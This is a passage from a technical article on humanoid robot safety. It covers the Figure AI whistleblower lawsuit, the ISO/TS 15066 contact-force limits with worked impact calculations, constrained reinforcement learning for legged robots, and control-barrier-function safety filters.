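Insurers have the same problem. They have almost no past claims to base prices on, 胡 reports, and manufacturers may not want to share their data. After a car accident, a police report assigns responsibility, but robot injuries usually get no comparable independent investigation. A lawyer told 胡 that the manufacturer doesn't have to pay unless there is evidence of a defect. Even if a defect exists, a family will have trouble finding that evidence without the robot's logs.

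Unitree could provide part of the missing data. Wang says the company could easily afford to deploy 10,000 robots for testing. If each ran for 100 hours, the company would have a million hours of data on how often its robots fall and how fast their limbs move afterwards. The test would not measure how often people stand within reach of a robot, because that depends on the venue.

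## Figure 02: impact forces and the limits set for contact with people

There are no measurements of how hard the robot hit in any of the injuries in China. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian company Figure AI, says he made such measurements on one of its humanoids, and that the company fired him after he warned managers about the results. He sued Figure AI, which was valued at 39 billion dollars, in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

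### What Gruendel alleges

In July 2025 Gruendel ran impact tests on Figure 02, a model that also worked in a BMW factory for 11 months. According to his complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He says he then warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and got no answer.

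He also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next to it. Press accounts differ on the depth of the gash in the stainless-steel door. Robotics and Automation News (2025) gives three-quarters of an inch and credits Futurism. But Futurism's own article, Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, quotes a figure of a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) from the complaint, as does Gizmodo, so the larger figure is probably a copying error. Depth is a poor measure of force because a refrigerator door is usually thin sheet metal over foam, and a narrow metal knuckle would cut deeper than a padded fist with the same force.

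Gruendel also alleges that Figure had no system for recording near misses and dropped the certification of an emergency stop. Kalil reports in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* that Gruendel says a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company told him on 2 September 2025 that the reason was a change in business direction. He also says he had received a raise and a good review only weeks before. His account, if true, is evidence about the company's motive but not about the robot's impact force.

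No court had tested any of the claims at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Gruendel could win without anyone establishing why the robot hit the refrigerator, because all three claims are about retaliation. The law firm DDG sets out their legal basis in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). One California statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Another presumes retaliation when an employee is dismissed within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer can rebut it. The case may still make test data and robot logs public, unless the parties settle first.

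### Which controller threw the punch?

Figure 02 used reinforcement learning for walking. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual training in parallel simulation with domain randomization, including trips, slips and shoves. The reward favoured copying recorded human walking, following speed commands, saving power and withstanding disturbances. On the real robot, a control loop running about 1,000 times a second uses torque measurements to correct for errors in the motor model. Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual tuning.

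No public evidence ties the punch to a learned policy. The walking policy could in principle produce a blow, because it swings the arms in time with the legs, and none of the reward terms that Figure lists concerns people nearby. But Helix, the vision-language-action model that Figure's robots also run, could have moved the arm too, as could a conventional program, a faulty joint sensor or a mistaken command from an operator.

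The same uncertainty applies to the impact tests. An engineer looking for the worst case would probably command a fast strike. The results would then show what the motors can do, but not how often any policy would produce such a strike.

### How the contact limits are set

Such tests usually use the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot systems, now includes those contact limits. The specification sets separate limits for pressure and force because a sharp corner can injure someone with a force that would be harmless from a flat palm.

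The pressure limits come from an experiment in Mainz. Researchers pressed a flat metal probe, 1.4 centimetres square, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adult volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. The limit for each point is the 75th percentile of the readings, so most of the volunteers felt pain at lower pressures. The force limits come from a review of earlier studies. Both sets of limits are meant to keep contact near the onset of pain, far below the level of serious injury.

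The specification also distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part, for example between its arm and a wall, and the force persists. In transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil, and the force lasts a fraction of a second. People tolerate brief forces better, so the transient limits for most regions are twice the quasi-static ones. The specification sets no transient limit for the skull, forehead and face because it does not permit impacts there.

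| Body region | Quasi-static limit | Transient limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Top speed of a 4 kg robot part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | None permitted | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | No impact allowed |
| Face | 65 N | None permitted | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | No impact allowed |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.93 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.15 m/s |
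| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.18 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.42 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.54 m/s |

### From a force to a speed

The last column of the table comes from a simple model in which a robot part of effective mass $m_R$ hits a body region at relative speed $v$. The body region is modeled as a spring of stiffness $k$ attached to a mass $m_H$.

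1. The spring compresses until robot and person move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that common speed is $m_R v/(m_R+m_H)$.
2. The kinetic energy that has gone into the spring by then is the difference between the energy before and after:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12\frac{m_R^2v^2}{m_R+m_H} = \tfrac12\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

3. A spring compressed by a force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives

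$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The quantity $\mu$ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. For the chest, $\mu = 4 \times 40/44 = 3.64$ kilograms and $k$ is 25,000 newtons per metre. With $F = 280$ newtons,

$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{3.64 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.93 \text{ metres per second}$$

At that speed the chest compresses by 11 millimetres and absorbs about 1.6 joules.

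The specification calculates the robot's effective mass, $m_R$, as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. An arm with 8 kilograms of moving parts therefore has an effective mass of 4 kilograms when it carries nothing. If it picks up a 2-kilogram pan, its effective mass rises to 6 kilograms and the speed limit for contact with the chest falls to 0.78 metres per second.

When the contact area $A$ is small, the pressure limit $p$ may be stricter than the force limit, and $F$ becomes $pA$. The transient limit for the breastbone is 240 newtons per square centimetre. A corner that touches half a square centimetre can press with at most 120 newtons, which lowers the speed limit to 0.40 metres per second. Rounding and padding a robot's edges therefore lets it move faster within the same limits.

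### What "twenty times" could mean

Solving the formula for force gives $F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$, which shows why Gruendel's figures are hard to interpret. If the 4-kilogram arm strikes at 5 metres per second, the model predicts a peak force of about 1,500 newtons on a chest and 2,800 on a forehead. On a fixed metal plate with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per millimetre (an illustrative value), the peak is 10,000 newtons. The peak force of the same blow therefore varies almost sevenfold with the stiffness of the target.

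For this reason, engineers measure impacts with devices that give way as a body would. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) describes an early prototype that reproduces the stiffness of different body regions. The press accounts of the lawsuit don't describe Gruendel's device or state which body region he meant.

They also leave the threshold unclear. The link to ISO/TS 15066 appears in a ChatGPT-written summary in Pascal's *The Perils of Accelerationism*, so it is weak evidence. If Gruendel did use those limits, twenty times the threshold would be 1,300 newtons for the face, 2,600 for the forehead, and 5,600 for a brief blow to the chest. In laboratory tests, skulls have fractured at forces from roughly 2,000 newtons on the side to 4,000 or more at the forehead. Of the three figures, only 5,600 newtons is more than twice a plausible fracture force, and only for the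 side of the head.

A 4-kilogram arm would have to hit a forehead at 10 metres per second, about the speed of a trained boxer's punch, to produce 5,600 newtons. A strong humanoid could physically reach that speed, since the hanging leg in the H1 example reached 8 metres per second at the foot. The spring model is unreliable for blows this hard, because tissue stiffens and bone breaks, but the order of magnitude supports the claim that such a robot could badly hurt someone. Neither side has published the test records needed to determine whether Figure 02 exceeded twice the fracture force.

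### Turning the limit into a constraint

A force limit of 280 newtons isn't very useful to a policy, because the force appears only after contact and peaks too soon. In the chest example, it peaks 19 milliseconds after first touch, and a policy that updates its targets 50 times a second makes at most one decision in that time. A speed limit applies before contact, and the robot can calculate its speed from its joint sensors.

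For each part $i$ of the robot, the constraint is

$$v_i \le \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu_i k}} \quad \text{whenever a person is within reach}$$

where $v_i$ is the speed toward the person. If a straight arm 0.6 metres long turns only at the shoulder, a limit of 0.93 metres per second at the hand becomes 1.55 radians per second at the joint. In a constrained Markov decision process, the engineer could charge a cost of 1 for every step in which any part moves too fast, and cap the average cost. As with the knee torque, the trained policy could still break the limit occasionally. A check outside the network, which a later section describes, can apply the limit to each command.

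Such a check might have stopped the punch at the refrigerator even if no one knew which controller produced it, provided the bad command passed through the check. It would not have helped if a joint sensor was reporting the wrong speed, or if a fault in the motor electronics moved the arm. The cause therefore matters even for a remedy that doesn't depend on how the policy works internally.

The constraint is practical because it applies only when a person is within reach. A walking robot's foot is in the air for at most about half of each stride, so it has to move forward at least twice as fast as the body. If the foot and shank have an effective mass of 4 kilograms and must stay below 0.54 metres per second to protect people's shins, the robot can walk at no more than 0.27 metres per second. To walk normally the rest of the time, it would need to detect people reliably.

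Detecting people matters even more for protecting the head, because impacts there are banned at any speed. The robot has to stop or turn aside before it touches anyone's head. A fixed arm in a factory can often work below head height, but a humanoid's hands can reach the face of a standing adult, and a child's face is lower still. 周 (2026), in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*, reports that Gruendel's plan for putting Figure's robots into homes focused on recognizing nearby objects and not hitting people or other living things. By his account, Adcock never replied to messages about it.

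The relative speed also includes the person's own movement. If someone walks toward the robot at 0.5 metres per second, a limit of 0.93 leaves only 0.43 for the arm. The pain data come from adults at work, so a robot that met every limit in the table could still hurt a toddler.

### Why a falling robot breaks the formula

The formula assumes that a controller sets the speed of the robot part, but in a fall the speed comes from gravity. After falling 4.4 centimetres, an object is moving at 0.93 metres per second.

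The effective mass is also wrong. Half the moving mass is a reasonable estimate for an arm bolted to the floor, where the base carries part of the load. When a humanoid topples, its whole body moves. Take a robot of 70 kilograms and 1.7 metres, and treat it as a uniform rod turning about its feet, as in the G1 example. A blow at the top then has an effective mass of a third of the total, or 23 kilograms. By the time the top has dropped to 1.3 metres, roughly the height of a standing adult's chest, its speed is

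$$v = \sqrt{3g(1.7-1.3)} \approx 3.4 \text{ metres per second}$$

The reduced mass is now 14.7 kilograms, and the peak force is about 2,100 newtons, more than seven times the transient limit of 280 newtons. To stay within that limit, the robot would have to hit the person at less than 0.46 metres per second. The top of the rod exceeds that speed after falling less than a centimetre.

The person may also not be free to recoil. A falling robot can knock someone down and land on top of them. The contact then becomes quasi-static, for which the chest limit is 140 newtons. If the chest carries half the robot's weight, the force is about 340 newtons, and it continues until someone lifts the robot off. The spring model also leaves out the work gravity does as the robot compresses the body.

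Limiting joint speed does little to prevent these impacts, because a robot can topple with every joint locked. Tighter limits may even cause falls by slowing a recovery step, as with the H1. Cutting the power doesn't help a robot that has to balance, either. A separate standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, is in preparation.

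## Training with constraints: torque, contact and smoothness limits on walking robots

Getting a neural network to respect a torque limit for a knee or a speed limit for a hand is harder than writing the limit down, because training only changes the network in ways that should raise a score. Researchers have found several ways to build limits into training, and have tried some of them on real quadrupeds and humanoids.

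### Maximizing a reward within limits

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions $C_k$ to the usual reward, each with a limit $d_k$. Training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \qquad J_{C_k}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C_k(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $J_{C_k}$ is the same kind of discounted sum, but of costs.

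*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses two types of constraint. A probabilistic constraint assigns a cost of 1 when something undesirable happens and 0 otherwise, so it limits how often that happens. An average constraint uses a physical quantity as the cost, such as the speed at which the feet slide along the ground, and limits its mean. To allow an event in at most 2.5% of steps with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the engineer sets the limit $d$ to $0.025/(1-0.99) = 2.5$, which is the discounted sum of a steady cost of 0.025 per step.

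The standard way to handle such a problem is to combine the reward and the costs into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\left(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\right), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Training updates the policy to increase $L$ and the multipliers $\lambda_k$ to decrease it. Each multiplier therefore rises and falls with its cost and can drop to zero, like the weight in the Minitaur's tilt constraint.

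### Why a constraint is not a penalty

The Lagrangian looks a lot like a reward with penalties, but an example with one variable shows the difference. Let $u$ be how hard a robot pushes off the ground, let the reward be $10u - u^2$, and suppose $u$ must not exceed 3. Without the limit, the reward is highest at $u = 5$.

A penalty of 4 per unit of push changes the objective to $10u - u^2 - 4u = 6u - u^2$, which is largest at $u = 3$, so the penalty keeps the push within the limit. If the engineer then changes the reward to $20u - u^2$ to make the robot go faster, the same penalty gives an objective of $16u - u^2$, which is largest at $u = 8$, far over the limit.

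A constraint keeps $u$ at 3. The slope of the new reward there is $20 - 2 \times 3 = 14$, so the multiplier has to rise from 4 to 14 to cancel it.

| Reward | Result with a fixed penalty of 4 | Result with the constraint $u \le 3$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4u - u^2$ | $u = 0$ | $u = 2$ | 0 |
| $10u - u^2$ | $u = 3$ | $u = 3$ | 4 |
| $20u - u^2$ | $u = 8$ | $u = 3$ | 14 |

The first row shows the opposite problem. The robot would stay below the limit even without a penalty, but the fixed penalty stops it from pushing at all.

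A penalty weight of 14 would have given the right answer in the last row, so a well-chosen penalty could have matched the constraint here. With the constraint, however, engineers don't have to find that weight. They often change rewards, and any change can make the old penalty weight wrong.

### Adjusting the multiplier

The most direct method runs the Lagrangian as a feedback loop. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, used it to train BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, to walk on less energy. For the energy limit, each round of training goes roughly like this:

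1. Thousands of simulated robots walk under the current policy, while the program records their rewards and the energy their motors use.
2. PPO changes the policy to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the energy cost.
3. The program compares the energy cost $J_C$ with its limit $d$ and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

4. The next round uses the new multiplier.

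In the example with the reward $20u - u^2$, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 4, the step size $\beta$ is 1, and the policy adapts fully between updates. Then $u$ starts at 8, which is 5 above the limit of 3, so the first update raises $\lambda$ to 9. After two more updates, $\lambda$ is 12.75 and $u$ is about 3.6. With further updates, $\lambda$ approaches 14 and $u$ approaches 3.

With $\beta = 4$, however, $\lambda$ would jump back and forth between 4 and 24 forever. Kim and colleagues avoided Lagrangian methods partly because training with them is often unstable. Huang and colleagues had less trouble. With step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, energy use settled at about the same level each time.

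The policy breaks the limit while the multiplier is still rising. This is harmless in a simulator, but it is one reason teams that trained on hardware also used recovery policies and soft floors.

### Putting a barrier in front of the limit

Interior-point policy optimization, the method that Kim and colleagues adapted, adds a term to the objective that falls toward minus infinity as a cost approaches its limit from below:

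$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\left(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\right)$$

The number $t$ sets how close to the limit the barrier takes effect. With $t = 1$, the reward $10u - u^2$ gives $u = 2.78$, and $20u - u^2$ gives $u = 2.93$. The barrier's penalty increases more steeply as $u$ approaches 3, so the same barrier works for both rewards without a multiplier to adjust.

The catch is that the logarithm is undefined for a policy that is already over the limit, as an untrained one nearly always is. Kim and colleagues solved this with temporary limits:

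1. The simulated robots run the current policy, and the program measures each cost. A single extra network predicts the future costs for all the constraints, which keeps the computation cheap.
2. Where a cost is over its limit, the program sets a temporary limit just above the current cost. If the real limit is 2.5 and the cost is 10, the temporary limit is $10 + 0.02 \times 2.5 = 10.05$.
3. The algorithm updates the policy to increase the reward plus the barrier terms. It uses TRPO, an older relative of PPO that checks each step before accepting it.
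4. As the costs fall, the temporary limits fall with them, until the real limits apply.

The results still depend on the settings. When the team made $t$ ten times larger, or loosened the temporary limits by the same factor, the barrier became too weak, and one measure of unwanted body motion ended up at about 0.45, above its limit of 0.35.

### Turning violations into a chance of ending the episode

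In ordinary training a fall ends the episode and cuts off all future reward. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, extend this idea to every limit, but let a small violation cut off only part of the reward. CaT is short for Constraints as Terminations, and it needs only a few extra lines of code around PPO:

1. At each step, the program measures the amount $c_i^+$ by which each quantity exceeds its limit, and divides it by $c_i^{\max}$, a running average of the largest violations in recent data.
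2. It caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability the engineer allows for that constraint.
3. The largest value over all the constraints becomes the termination probability:

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\ 1\right)$$

4. The algorithm multiplies the reward at this step, and all later rewards, by $1-\delta$. The simulation itself carries on, so the policy can learn how to get back within the limit.

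Suppose a joint with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres produces 3.6, a violation of 0.6. If the largest recent violation is 1.2 and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25, then $\delta = 0.25 \times 0.6/1.2 = 0.125$. This reduces an expected return of 100 by 12.5.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p^{\max}$ to 1 for the limits that matter most, including collisions of the knees or body and hard foot impacts. For the rest, such as torque, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they set it to 1 for every limit, the simulated robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and so never received any reward.

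*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) describes soft constraints as strong preferences rather than guarantees, because their lower termination probabilities let a policy keep breaking them whenever this gains it more reward than it loses. In the Lagrangian method the multiplier can keep rising until the policy complies, but in CaT the termination probability cannot rise above $p^{\max}$. A soft torque limit in CaT is therefore closer to a penalty than its name suggests, since the engineer chooses the limit but not how often the robot may exceed it.

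They also found that adding CaT to an existing reward can cause a problem, because the factor $1-\delta$ shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If the robot normally loses 0.4 for using too much power, it loses only 0.3 when $\delta$ is 0.25 and nothing when $\delta$ is 1. Breaking a limit therefore reduces the penalty for using too much power. They instead reward low power use with a positive term such as $e^{-P/\mu}$, where $P$ is the power and $\mu$ a constant, so that a violation can only reduce the total.

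### No agreement on the best method

In 2023, Lee, Schroth and colleagues compared several constrained algorithms for a quadruped. According to *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026), separating constraints from rewards in that study made training simpler and improved the transfer to the real robot. Lee's team ran a version of the P3O algorithm on a wheeled quadruped. P3O applies a fixed-weight penalty only while a limit is exceeded. In the example with the reward $20u - u^2$, any weight of at least 14 would hold $u$ at 3, while a weight of 4 would again allow $u$ to reach 8.

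Other comparisons, all in simulation, disagree about which method works best. Chane-Sane and colleagues found that their robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time with CaT and 8% with their own version of P3O. Kim and colleagues got a higher reward from the interior-point method than from P3O, which ended up right at several of its limits. For BRUCE, Huang and colleagues found that the interior-point method either failed to meet the energy limit or made the robot so cautious that its episodes ended early. P3O was slow to meet the limits, and CRPO, which switches between improving the reward and reducing a constraint violation, was unstable. Huang and colleagues chose the Lagrangian method instead.

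Each team concluded that its own choice was best after testing it on its own robot against alternatives it had set up itself, so these results don't support a general ranking.

### Results on real robots

Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) applied CaT to Bolt, an armless biped whose feet each touch the ground at a single point, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*. Panchal and colleagues used an extended version of CaT to reduce jerky movement in the Unitree G1.

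| Study | Robot | Example of a limit | Result | Comparison | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Raibo, a quadruped | At most 2.5% of joints over their torque limit, on average | 0.2% in about 25 minutes outdoors | None on hardware | Real robot |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Solo-12, a light quadruped | 3 N·m at each joint | Some joint over the limit 0.5% of the time | No unconstrained policy on hardware | Real robot |
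| Roux and colleagues | Bolt, a biped | Foot force, value not given | No violation rate | None measured | Real robot |
| Huang and colleagues | BRUCE, a 4.8 kg humanoid | Average motor power of 2.5 W | 1.7 W | 3.9 W with PPO, 9.1 W with MPC | Real robot |
| Panchal and colleagues | Unitree G1 | Arm joint acceleration of 20 rad/s² | Average of 1.75 rad/s², no violation rate | 3.82 rad/s² with smoothness penalties | Real robot |
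| Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues | Unitree Go2 with an arm | 35 N·m at the knee | Over the limit 0.006% of the time | 13.92% without soft limits | Simulation only |

The percentages for Raibo and Solo-12 are not comparable. Kim and colleagues measure the share of joints over their limits, so one joint of the twelve over its limit counts as only a twelfth. A figure of 0.2% could therefore mean that some joint was over its torque limit for as much as 2.4% of the time, or 36 seconds in the 25 minutes. Likewise, their limit of 2.5% would let one joint exceed its torque limit 30% of the time.

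The researchers could check only joint angle, speed and torque on the real robot, and all three stayed within the allowed rates. There are no hardware figures for the other constraints, such as those on foot sliding and body contact. The constraints applied only to a teacher policy. The student policy that ran on Raibo learned by copying the teacher, with no constraints of its own.

Solo-12 had to cross stairs both head-on and sideways, a slope, and a platform about as high as its body. The version in the table succeeded in 79% of 160 attempts, but it often did not attempt the stairs sideways. Chane-Sane and colleagues also tried making the commanded speed a constraint instead of a reward. That version succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit more often, 1.7% of the time.

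A third version had to follow posture and gait rules on every surface, although the team had designed those rules for flat ground. It succeeded only 34% of the time, and its torque violations rose to 3.7%, probably because it had to strain to keep its body level while climbing.

Bolt withstood many of the team's more than 300 pushes and recovered when someone pulled a carpet from under it. After the team changed the gait constraint and retrained the policy, Bolt also made over 50 jumps in a row. The average ground force was about 90% of the robot's weight per foot, and Roux and colleagues conclude from this that the force limit held in practice. But the peak force when a foot lands is what damages a leg, and it is hard to infer from an average.

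With the energy constraint, BRUCE used less than half as much motor power as with PPO and about a fifth as much as with the model predictive controller (MPC), averaged over ten runs of ten seconds. The team's headline figure, six times less than MPC, comes from the energy curve of a single run. The robot also bent its knees less and stepped more lightly. In simulation, the team had tried penalty weights across three orders of magnitude, and none produced both low energy use and stable walking.

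Panchal and colleagues gave the G1's arms much tighter limits than its legs and waist, which need to react quickly. They also made the pressure start early, at 70% of each limit. At a fraction $\hat c$ of the limit between 0.7 and 1, the termination probability is

$$\delta = p^{\max}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{\hat c - 0.7}{0.3}\right)^2\right]$$

An arm joint with a limit of 4 newton-metres and a $p^{\max}$ of 0.5 already has a $\delta$ of 0.375 at 3.4 newton-metres, which is 85% of its limit.

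In simulation, the arms exceeded the limit on how fast commands may change in 0.12% of steps with the constraint, 0.18% with a carefully designed smoothness penalty, and 1.43% with plain CaT. CaT was at a disadvantage because it was trained with the looser leg limits for the whole body. The penalty result is more interesting because the penalty came close to the constraint on most measures.

On the real G1, the arms' average acceleration roughly halved, while the difference for the legs was small. The robot also carried a 1.2-kilogram load on its hand without help, whereas an operator had to step in during the comparison runs.

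The lunar study simulated a quadruped reaching for targets with an arm in a sixth of Earth's gravity. It has the clearest comparison between training with and without soft limits, although the policy in the right-hand column kept the hard limits on falls, impacts and unwanted contact:

| Limit | Time over the limit, all constraints | Time over the limit, hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque, 35 N·m | 0.006% | 13.92% |
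| Leg joints within 0.4 rad of the default pose | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed, 0.25 m/s | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Sliding of loaded feet, 0.2 m/s | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The figure for body speed is high because the soft speed limit was nearly incompatible with the task. Some targets were 2.5 metres away and an episode lasted ten seconds, so the robot could reach them in time without breaking the limit only by moving at exactly 0.25 metres per second from the first instant. It exceeded the limit instead.

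### What the limits guarantee

A policy can meet every limit in training and still do things an engineer would want to rule out. Suppose a foot's average sliding speed may not exceed 0.2 metres per second. A foot that slides at 0.1 metres per second 95% of the time and at 2 metres per second the rest averages 0.195, so it meets the constraint. A limit on how often violations occur ignores their size, so a torque 1% over the limit counts the same as one that is double the limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues caution that their own violation times have this weakness.

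The right kind of limit depends on the hazard. A motor overheats because of what it does over minutes, so a limit on average power suits it well. But a single overload can break a gear tooth, so the cap in the joint's own control loop is much more useful for protecting gears than a limit on an average.

The policy can still violate hard constraints in CaT, although it has a strong incentive not to because a violation removes all future reward. The lunar robot had no violations in 5,000 episodes. By the rule used for Spot's test fleet, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one violation in about 1,700 episodes, or one every four to five hours of operation. The team suggests adding a certified safety filter.

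The figures also apply only to the conditions in which the robot trained or was tested. On steeper simulated hills, the lunar robot's time over the speed limit rose slightly, from 11.7% to 15.1%. Constraints also don't narrow the sim-to-real gap by themselves. If the simulator leaves out joint friction, the real Bolt robot collapses as soon as the policy starts, however well the policy satisfied its constraints in training.

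More constraints don't always help. When Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot sliding and foot height, the simulated humanoid BRUCE fell sooner, and no algorithm met the self-collision limit. They suspect that a humanoid has far fewer gaits that satisfy every constraint at once than a quadruped does, because its feet cover such a small area of ground. The network that predicted costs may also have lacked the information needed to predict self-collisions.

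Constraints also cover only the hazards that designers thought to specify. These studies set many limits (more than 60 on Solo-12), but they concern the robot's own joints, posture, energy and contact with the ground. None of them accounts for people nearby, such as a child standing in front of a performing G1.

### Limits that an engineer can read

Kim and colleagues make a more modest case for constraints, based mainly on saving engineers' time, and it holds up against most of these objections. A torque limit has a unit and often comes straight from the robot's description file, while a penalty weight only has meaning relative to all the other weights.

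In one demonstration, a simulated quadruped bumped its body, slid its feet and did not use the trotting gait it was supposed to. With penalties, fixing all three problems took nine rounds of training. In one round, a penalty weight of 10,000 stopped the sliding but cut the reward for speed from 0.96 to 0.78, so the engineer went back to 1,000. With constraints, it took three rounds, one for each limit. The researchers had an interest in promoting their method, and an experienced engineer might have needed fewer than nine rounds with penalties.

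Their test on another robot is stronger evidence. They tuned both approaches for Raibo, then applied them in simulation to ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy, changing nothing except an automatic correction for weight. The policy with constraints followed speed commands about as well as before, while the policy with twelve reward terms did much worse. Across seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms, they had to retune only one reward weight, although they adjusted some limits to each robot's size and shape.

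Setting constraints still takes some trial and error. Huang and colleagues tried five energy limits, from 20 to 100 joules per episode, before settling on 60. Panchal and colleagues based their limits on measurements of an existing policy, but found that starting the pressure at 50% of the limit instead of 70% ruined training. In their tests, a stricter setting cut violations further but raised the average speed error from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second.

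Stating a limit in physical units helps most after training, when someone other than the designer has to judge the policy. An inspector can compare a torque limit of 35 newton-metres with the gearbox's data sheet, then count violations in the robot's log. Neither check is possible with a penalty weight of 0.002. To judge whether the gearbox is safe, the inspector would also need the highest torque in the log, because a count of violations doesn't show how large they were.

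## Safety filters: overriding a learned policy at run time

A safety filter checks each command while the robot is running and can stop a bad one, whereas constrained training can only make violations rare. Any guarantee the filter offers comes from a calculation about the robot's motion.

### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the form that most later work follows, with cars as their example. The engineer writes a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The states with $h(x) \ge 0$ form the safe set. To keep the robot in this set, every command must satisfy

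$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose $h$ is the clearance between a robot and a pillar, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. With half a metre of clearance, the robot may approach the pillar at up to 1 metre per second. At 10 centimetres it may approach at 0.2 metres per second, and at zero it may not approach at all. Solving the inequality gives $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a clearance that starts out positive never reaches zero.

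Some earlier methods required $dh/dt \ge 0$ throughout the safe set, so a robot ten metres from a wall could never move closer to it. The newer condition, $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$, lets the robot approach. It also helps if something pushes the robot out of the safe set. There $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha h$ is positive and the command has to bring the robot back.

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one from the policy. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the calculation in a compact form:

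$$\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

Here $U$ is the set of commands that the motors can carry out. If the robot has 0.3 metres of clearance, it may approach the pillar at no more than 0.6 metres per second. When the policy commands 1 metre per second forward and 0.5 sideways, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Computers can solve such problems quickly. Ames and colleagues cite related controllers that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on model cars.

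### Braking in time

The pillar example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. If the command is an acceleration, clearance alone doesn't work as a barrier function. The clearance changes at a rate of $-v$ at any moment, whatever acceleration the filter picks, so the filter can't immediately change that rate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) states the general requirement that the rate of change of $h$ has to depend directly on the command.

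The usual solution is to subtract the stopping distance. If a robot approaches an obstacle at speed $v$ from a distance $d$, and can slow down by at most $a$, then

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

is the distance that would remain if it braked as hard as possible. Ames and colleagues used a barrier of this form to keep a simulated car within 0.9 metres of the centre of its lane. With $a = 2$ metres per second squared and $d = 1$ metre, $h$ reaches zero at 2 metres per second, which is therefore the speed limit at that distance.

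For an acceleration $u$, differentiating $h$ gives $dh/dt = -v(1 + u/a)$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

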